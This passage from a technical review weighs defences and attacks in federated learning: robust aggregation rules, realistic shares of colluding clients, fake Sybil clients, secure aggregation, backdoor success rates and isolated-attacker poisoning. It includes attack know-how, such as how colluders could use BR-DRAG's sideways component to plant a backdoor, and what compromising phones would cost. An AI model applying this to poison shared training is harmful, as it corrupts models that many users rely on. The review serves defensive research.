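This is a large improvement when malicious clients are rare. With one in 100 and $\kappa=1$, the ratio falls to 0.16. With ten in 100, the formula promises an improvement only if $\kappa$ was above 8 to begin with, and with four in 17, as in the experiments, it never does. The measured results were much better than that. The table gives the lowest accuracy of each combination under five attacks on MNIST with very uneven data:

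| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Training without attackers reached 98 per cent accuracy, so even the best combination lost 19 points under its worst attack. Mixing didn't always help. Under the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median reached 92.0 per cent alone, 81.3 with mixing and 39.8 with bucketing. Bucketing probably did so badly because four colluders can spoil four of the nine buckets formed by pairing 17 clients. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would still prefer mixing, because it gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy.

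Mixing requires the distances between all pairs of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as it does for Krum. It also disadvantages honest clients with rare data, because the average of a client's $n-f$ nearest neighbours leaves out the $f$ updates farthest from it. For most clients, the excluded updates will include the most unusual honest ones.

### Reducing the drift itself

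SCAFFOLD reduces the spread among honest clients' updates, which the methods so far only tolerate. Each client keeps a record $h_i$ of its usual gradient, and the server keeps the average $\bar h$ of these records. At every local step, the client adds $\bar h-h_i$ to its gradient, which removes the predictable part of its difference from the others. If honest clients then agree more closely, colluders have less room to deviate. But the server builds $\bar h$ from what clients report, so colluders could try to poison the correction as well.

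Xiao and colleagues avoid the separate records. In their method, DRAG, the server sends out a running average $r$ of its earlier updates. A client with update $g$ calculates

$$\lambda=c\,\big(1-\cos(g,r)\big)$$

and then replaces $g$ with a mixture of $(1-\lambda)$ parts $g$ and $\lambda$ parts of a vector that has $g$'s length and $r$'s direction. With $c=0.25$, a client whose update is perpendicular to $r$ keeps three quarters of it. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, DRAG reached 70 per cent accuracy within 600 rounds in a setting where SCAFFOLD and other methods needed more than 1,400.

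DRAG alone offers no protection, because malicious clients help to determine $r$ and need not correct anything. For use under attack, Xiao and colleagues propose BR-DRAG. The server calculates $r$ by training on a small, vetted data set of its own, 3,000 examples by default. It then corrects every update itself and scales it to the length of $r$:

$$v=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g+\lambda\,r .$$

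In the experiments $c$ was 0.5. Working out the formula for that value shows how little freedom a client has left. The table gives the part of the corrected update that points along $r$ and the part at right angles to it, as multiples of the length of $r$:

| Cosine between the client's update and r | Along r | At right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
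| −1 | 1 | 0 |

No client can push the model against $r$, and an update that directly opposes $r$ is turned into $r$. This explains how training could continue when Xiao and colleagues made 60 per cent of the clients malicious, a level at which a server without trusted data cannot tell which clients are honest. The lower bound for heterogeneous data doesn't apply here, because the server has information that no client can falsify.

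In two CIFAR-10 tests with sign flipping, uneven data and 30 per cent of 40 clients malicious, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust, an older method that uses a trusted data set, by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points. FLTrust ignores any update that points away from the server's own, including those from honest clients with unusual data. BR-DRAG keeps part of these updates. It also continued to train under the Min-Max attack, which defeated two versions of the geometric median.

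The last column of the table shows what colluders could still do. If they send updates at 60 degrees to $r$, all with the same sideways part, each contributes a sideways push of 0.65. Colluders controlling 30 per cent of the clients would move the model sideways by about a fifth of the length of $r$ in every round. The server sends $r$ to all clients, so an attacker can calculate this direction. None of the five attacks in the experiments did so. All five aimed to lower accuracy in general, whereas a backdoor would need a sideways push.

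BR-DRAG also depends mostly on the server's data. If an honest client's update has a cosine of 0.1 with $r$, about nine tenths of the corrected update's movement along $r$ comes from $r$ itself. Accuracy fell when Xiao and colleagues shrank the trusted set, corrupted part of it or removed three of its classes. They did not compare BR-DRAG with a model trained on the 3,000 trusted examples alone, so it is unclear how much the clients added. The server's extra computation took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as a client's local training on the same hardware, which matters little for most servers. Finding clean data that resemble all the clients' private data will often be harder.

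In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) assume that the first training rounds contain no attackers, and use these rounds in place of trusted data. The server groups the updates in these rounds by cosine similarity, treats the largest dense group as normal, and records the mean and variance of its similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts only updates whose scores fit this profile. They report that GShield raised accuracy on the class under attack by 43 to 65 per cent.

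GShield's profile reflects how much honest clients differ, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But a client with rare data may lie outside the largest group from the start, and GShield deliberately filters out such updates as low-quality. If users' data later change, the profile becomes outdated. Colluders who take part in the early rounds can also help shape the profile. The threat model covers only attackers who relabel one class as another and then train normally, without adjusting their updates to fit the profile.

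### What drift hides from the attacker

An attacker that sees only its own clients has to estimate the honest average from them, and drift makes the estimate worse. If $m$ colluders hold a random sample of the data, their estimate is typically off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\zeta^2}{m}} .$$

Averaging over many rounds removes the noise from this error but leaves $\zeta/\sqrt{m}$. For $m=12$ colluders with noise $\sigma=1$ and drift $\zeta=2$, the error is 0.65 after one round and never falls below 0.58. Without drift, it would be 0.29 after one round and keep shrinking. If all the compromised clients come from one place and hold similar data, the error stays close to 2 even with twelve of them.

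Drift makes the attack less precise, but it does not expose the attacker as much, because it also widens the spread of honest updates. In a single round, $m$ colluders with a random sample of the data misjudge the centre of the honest updates by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ honest standard deviations, whatever the drift. For twelve colluders the error is 0.29 standard deviations, which is accurate enough for the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Attacks that need the exact honest updates, for instance to cancel them or to stay just below a filter's threshold, lose more effectiveness. HIDRA lost more than half its effect on CIFAR-10 when it had to rely on the colluders' own updates, even though all the clients in that test drew their data from the same distribution.

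The attacker has other ways to learn the honest average. The change from one global model to the next reveals the last combined update, and under plain averaging the colluders can subtract their own contribution from it. PoisonedFL needs no estimate of the honest average, since it pushes in a random direction chosen before training. Most of the experiments in which clients' data differ don't show how much the handicap matters, because the attacker had far more than a few clients' data. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, for example, the malicious clients had access to the entire data set.

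## How many colluding clients an attacker can field

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker between a tenth and a third of the clients. To shift the average by $\Delta$, each of $m$ colluders among $n$ clients has to deviate by $n\Delta/m$, which is $5\Delta$ if a fifth of the clients collude and $1000\Delta$ if only a thousandth do. The colluders also have to participate in the same round, because a colluder who is alone in a round has to produce the whole shift.

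The table applies this to a server that picks 50 clients at random each round. Deviations and shifts are averages over many rounds, measured in standard deviations of the honest clients' updates.

| Colluding share | Deviation each needs for a shift of 0.3 | Shift if each deviates by 1.5 | Rounds with at least two colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.15 | 97% |
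| 1% | 30 | 0.015 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.0015 | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 0.00015 | 0.001% |

Attacking over more rounds doesn't make up for controlling a small share of the clients. In the earlier example with a quadratic loss, the excess loss grows with the square of the bias. An attacker with 0.1 per cent of the clients introduces a bias 200 times smaller than one with 20 per cent, so the excess loss ends up 40,000 times smaller.

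### What a compromised phone costs

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers assume far too many colluding clients. At the time, researchers assumed that up to 25 per cent of clients colluded when they studied attacks, and up to 50 per cent when they studied defences. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider up to 0.1 per cent of clients realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01 per cent for model poisoning.

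The second figure is lower because model poisoning requires breaking into the device. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, rent a botnet, or hijack a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep updating the code as the app's training tasks change, which happens often. Anyone with that access could make money more directly by stealing logins or deploying ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

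Buying 250 million phones at $25 each would cost over $6 billion, while buying 100,000, or 0.01 per cent of a billion, would cost $2.5 million. The same 100,000 phones would be 10 per cent of a deployment with a million users, so the argument is strongest for the largest apps. The percentages come from surveys and from discussion at a Google workshop in 2020, and nobody had counted compromised clients.

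Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning altogether for banks and hospitals, because members are bound by contract, run professionally maintained software and risk criminal liability. These conditions make a breach unlikely, but a single compromised hospital in a group of ten would give an attacker 10 per cent of the clients.

### What so few clients achieved

Their simulations used up to 34,000 clients and produced two rather different results, one for plain averaging and one for robust rules.

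Shejwalkar and colleagues report that with plain averaging the model "converges with high accuracy". On the handwriting set FEMNIST, model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of the clients, about three of 34,000, lowered accuracy by about 2 points according to the results section, but by 10 points (from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent) according to the introduction. Both figures probably understate the damage, because the paper uses the best accuracy the model reached in any round. If the server picks 50 clients for each of 500 rounds, at least one of the three will be picked in about nine runs out of ten. They write that one such client stops all further learning, since nothing limits the length of its update. The best accuracy may therefore come from a round before any malicious client was picked. A server that kept old versions could restore that model, but it would first have to notice the damage.

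The evidence for robust rules is better. Norm clipping, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum each lost at most 1 point at the fractions Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of the clients, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and clipping lost less than 5 points. They conclude that clipping, which takes hardly more computation than averaging, is enough for phone deployments. Limiting the size of each client's data set was also very effective against data poisoning.

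These runs predate PoisonedFL, an attack that pushes the model in one fixed direction throughout training, so its effect builds up over the rounds more than that of the attacks used in the runs. But PoisonedFL's smallest reported test had 5 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones, nearly fifty times the share in the 5,000-round runs.

### Fake clients

Researchers who design fake-client attacks accept that compromising so many genuine phones is unrealistic. For this reason, *MPAF* has the attacker add fake clients instead, which security researchers call Sybils. Xie, Fang and Gong, who designed PoisonedFL, point out that an attacker can simulate Android phones on a laptop with an emulator.

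Fake clients have no genuine training data, so the attack has to work without any. In MPAF, the attacker picks a randomly initialised model, which is about as accurate as guessing, and every fake client sends updates that pull the shared model towards it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the simplest end of a range of attacks that differ in cost and impact.

Each fake client is cheap, but an attacker needs many of them. Making up 10 per cent of a deployment with a million genuine phones would take about 111,000 fakes. The attacker might need fewer, because the server picks only from available devices. If a tenth of the genuine phones are available at any time and the fakes always report that they are available, about 11,000 fakes would make up 10 per cent of the devices the server can pick from.

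Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this route by assuming that production systems already keep Sybils out. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning. They cite a report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows that people create fake accounts on that scale and that a provider can catch many of them. The two sides agree about compromised phones, so their disagreement is over how well servers can check who is connecting.

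Attestation requires a device to prove to the server that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. Where it works, it stops emulated phones and makes rooted ones harder to use, but it doesn't stop an owner from feeding false data to an unmodified app. Registration ties each client to a person or an organisation, which limits how many identities one attacker can have. It doesn't help when malware takes over a phone that is already registered. An attacker who faces both checks must either use data poisoning or break into real devices in a way that attestation doesn't detect.

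### Who turns up in a round

An attacker with enough clients still depends on which of them the server picks. If a fraction $\delta$ of a large population colludes and the server draws $k$ clients at random, the chance that exactly $j$ of them are colluders is

$$\binom{k}{j}\,\delta^{\,j}(1-\delta)^{k-j} .$$

With $k=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, colluders make up half or more of the clients in 0.16 per cent of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 80 per cent. Some rules' guarantees stop holding well before colluders reach half. With ten updates, Krum's guarantee covers up to three malicious clients. Bulyan's requires at least $4f+3$ updates to cover $f$ malicious clients, so it covers only one. The number of colluders exceeds Krum's limit in 1.3 per cent of rounds and Bulyan's in 26 per cent.

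Colluders are more likely to make up half or more of a round by chance when each round samples few clients. With 50 clients per round and 10 per cent of all clients colluding, this happens in about one round in a trillion. Phone deployments typically pick at least 50 clients, and in groups of hospitals most members take part every time, so the colluding share varies little. The risk is greatest in systems that draw a handful of clients from a modest population, as many experiments do.

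If colluders are the majority in a round, no aggregation rule that uses only that round's updates can protect it. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) has the server store the last running average it received from each client. In every round, the server applies its robust rule to vectors from all clients, using new ones from those who took part and stored ones from the rest. If ten of 100 clients collude and six of them are among the ten clients in a round, the rule receives ten malicious vectors out of 100 instead of six out of ten.

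Stored vectors go out of date, so the server shrinks them over time. If each client takes part with probability $p$ and $\alpha$ is the weight of a new gradient $g_i$, the vector for client $i$ becomes

$$m_i^{t}=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1}+\alpha\,g_i^{t} & \text{if the client takes part,}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a vector keeps about 60 per cent of its length after ten missed rounds. Every vector shrinks by the same factor whether or not its client takes part, which removes one source of random variation. Otsuka and colleagues prove that the permanent error is of order $c\,\delta\zeta^2$, the same as when every client takes part. The method therefore removes the extra risk from sampling but not the error from client drift.

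The proof allows for very few colluders. In the paper's simplified case, with an aggregation constant of $c=10$ and a tenth of the clients taking part, the colluding share must stay below 0.19 per cent. The experiments used a far larger share, with five malicious clients out of 25. In the harder setting, each client took part with a probability of 10 per cent, so colluders outnumbered honest clients in roughly one round in 13. Two of the three comparison methods collapsed within the first pass through the data, and the third was more stable but less accurate. The new method reached the highest accuracy in most settings but did badly with some aggregation rules.

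Storage is a serious obstacle when the clients are phones. Storing a vector for each of a million clients would take about 4 terabytes for a model with a million parameters, and most vectors would be hundreds of rounds old. A colluder's vector also still counts in rounds when the colluder doesn't participate. Otsuka and colleagues left testing an attack designed to exploit this to future work.

### When the server receives only the sum

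Secure aggregation rules out stored vectors because it hides every individual update. Suppose two clients want to send 5 and 9. They agree on a secret random number, say 100, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 105 and −91. It can't work out either original number from these, but it can add them to get the correct total, 14. In a full protocol, many clients mask their updates against each other this way, so the server learns only the total.

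If the server can't see individual updates, it can't take their median, look for nearest neighbours, compare directions or keep a record of each client. The attacker also no longer needs many colluders, because one update of unlimited length is enough to ruin the model. Even if only 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, a round of 50 clients will include a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. A low share of colluding clients therefore protects the server only if each client's contribution is limited.

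Cryptographic range proofs, where they work, can still limit the length of hidden updates. The client software can also clip the update before masking it, but this constrains only clients that run the software unmodified, so it relies on attestation. Giving every client equal weight stops attackers from gaining influence by claiming huge data sets, provided the protocol also stops them from scaling the update itself.

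The server can always clip the total, which caps the damage per round, but a single enormous update would still outweigh the honest clients' updates and set the total's direction. A better option is to divide the clients into small groups, learn one sum per group and apply a robust rule to the sums. This has the same drawback as bucketing, since one colluder corrupts its whole group's sum, and it reveals a little more about each client. None of these measures can detect a backdoor in an update within the length limit.

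### Backdoors under random participation

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, tested backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions, with a server that sees individual updates. The attacker controlled 10 per cent of the clients and the server picked participants at random. On CIFAR-10 it picked ten of 100, so about three quarters of rounds contained at most one malicious client. The attack lasted 300 rounds and began after the model had converged. The table shows how often the trigger worked, as a percentage averaged over the last 30 of those rounds:

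| Rule | One fixed trigger | Trigger split among clients | IBA (optimised trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 37.8 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 61.6 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 100 |

The split trigger, from the distributed backdoor attack, did worse than an undivided trigger of the same size under every rule in the table. On FEMNIST it worked less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the undivided trigger under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues attribute this to timing. All the attackers took part together in the original experiments, and when they recreated that condition, the split trigger became stronger and lasted longer.

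Two other attacks, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, aim to make backdoors last. Their success depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data, because different data made the clients' updates point in different directions. An attacker who controls all the clients can easily give them the same data, but this is another condition that papers often don't state. Dao and colleagues also found programming errors in released attack code. Fixing one in A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, made it significantly less efficient.

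The trimmed mean, geometric median and FoolsGold defences let the fixed trigger through more often than plain averaging did. Krum stopped it, but in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with no attack, Krum reached only 46.9 per cent accuracy, while averaging reached 86.6 per cent. Krum also failed when all the attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round, because those updates were close to each other. The backdoor then worked 75.8 per cent of the time under Krum and 0.8 per cent under the trimmed mean.

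IBA is an exception to the finding that attacks are weaker than claimed, since it beat every rule in the table. On CIFAR-10, however, its trigger worked up to 60 per cent of the time before any malicious client had sent an update, so part of its success came from weaknesses the model already had rather than from poisoning.

### Attackers who never communicate

Colluders usually exchange data or updates before they decide what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider this impractical for hundreds of thousands of phones, because firewalls could detect the traffic and the whole attack could fail with its control server. In their attack, each compromised client works alone. It trains honestly to get a result $\phi$ and then sends

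$$\phi-\mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|} .$$

It chooses the distance $\mu$ from the typical size of past changes in the global model, which every participant can observe.

The text calls $\phi$ an update, but the notation defines it as the client's whole local model. If the notation is right, every attacker pulls all the weights towards zero. Local models start from the same global model and resemble each other closely, so the attackers would push in almost the same direction without exchanging anything. If $\phi$ is an update, the attackers' directions are only as similar as those of honest updates.

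With 20 per cent of the clients malicious, Mouri and colleagues compared this with attacks that coordinate. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost on CIFAR-10:

| Rule | XFED | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51 | 39 | 16 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 22 | 22 | 21 | 3 |
| FLAME | 68 | 62 | 28 | 9 |
| FLTrust | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

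On these four rules, the isolated attackers did at least as well as the coordinated ones, or fell short by no more than about half a point. PoisonedFL did far worse here against Multi-Krum and FLAME than in its designers' own tests. These runs lasted only about 250 rounds, which puts an attack that builds up slowly at a disadvantage.

Attackers don't need to communicate during training, at least if they only want to lower accuracy. They do need a common plan, and the malware supplies it, because every infected phone runs the same code and receives the same global model. By this report's definition they still collude, but in advance. With live communication, they could also pool their data to estimate the honest average, make their updates less alike, or count how many of them the server had picked and attack only in favourable rounds.

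An attacker using XFED still needs to control many clients. On MNIST, 5 per cent of the clients were enough to break five of the defences, but that is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues reject the claim that plain averaging protects real systems, yet their main tests use 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They argue that malware can spread silently to a significant proportion of devices. But malware that never contacts its makers can't easily be updated when the app changes, and Shejwalkar and colleagues listed the need for such updates among the attacker's difficulties. Most of the XFED experiments also simulate small groups of organisations, and Mouri and colleagues think that breaching several members of such a group is extremely difficult.

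Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which malware infects Android phones, detects when Gboard is training and alters the update before the phone sends it. They cite real malware such as Triada and Joker as evidence that phones can be infected this way, but neither *XFED* nor *Back to the Drawing Board* documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because operators may not notice an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85.
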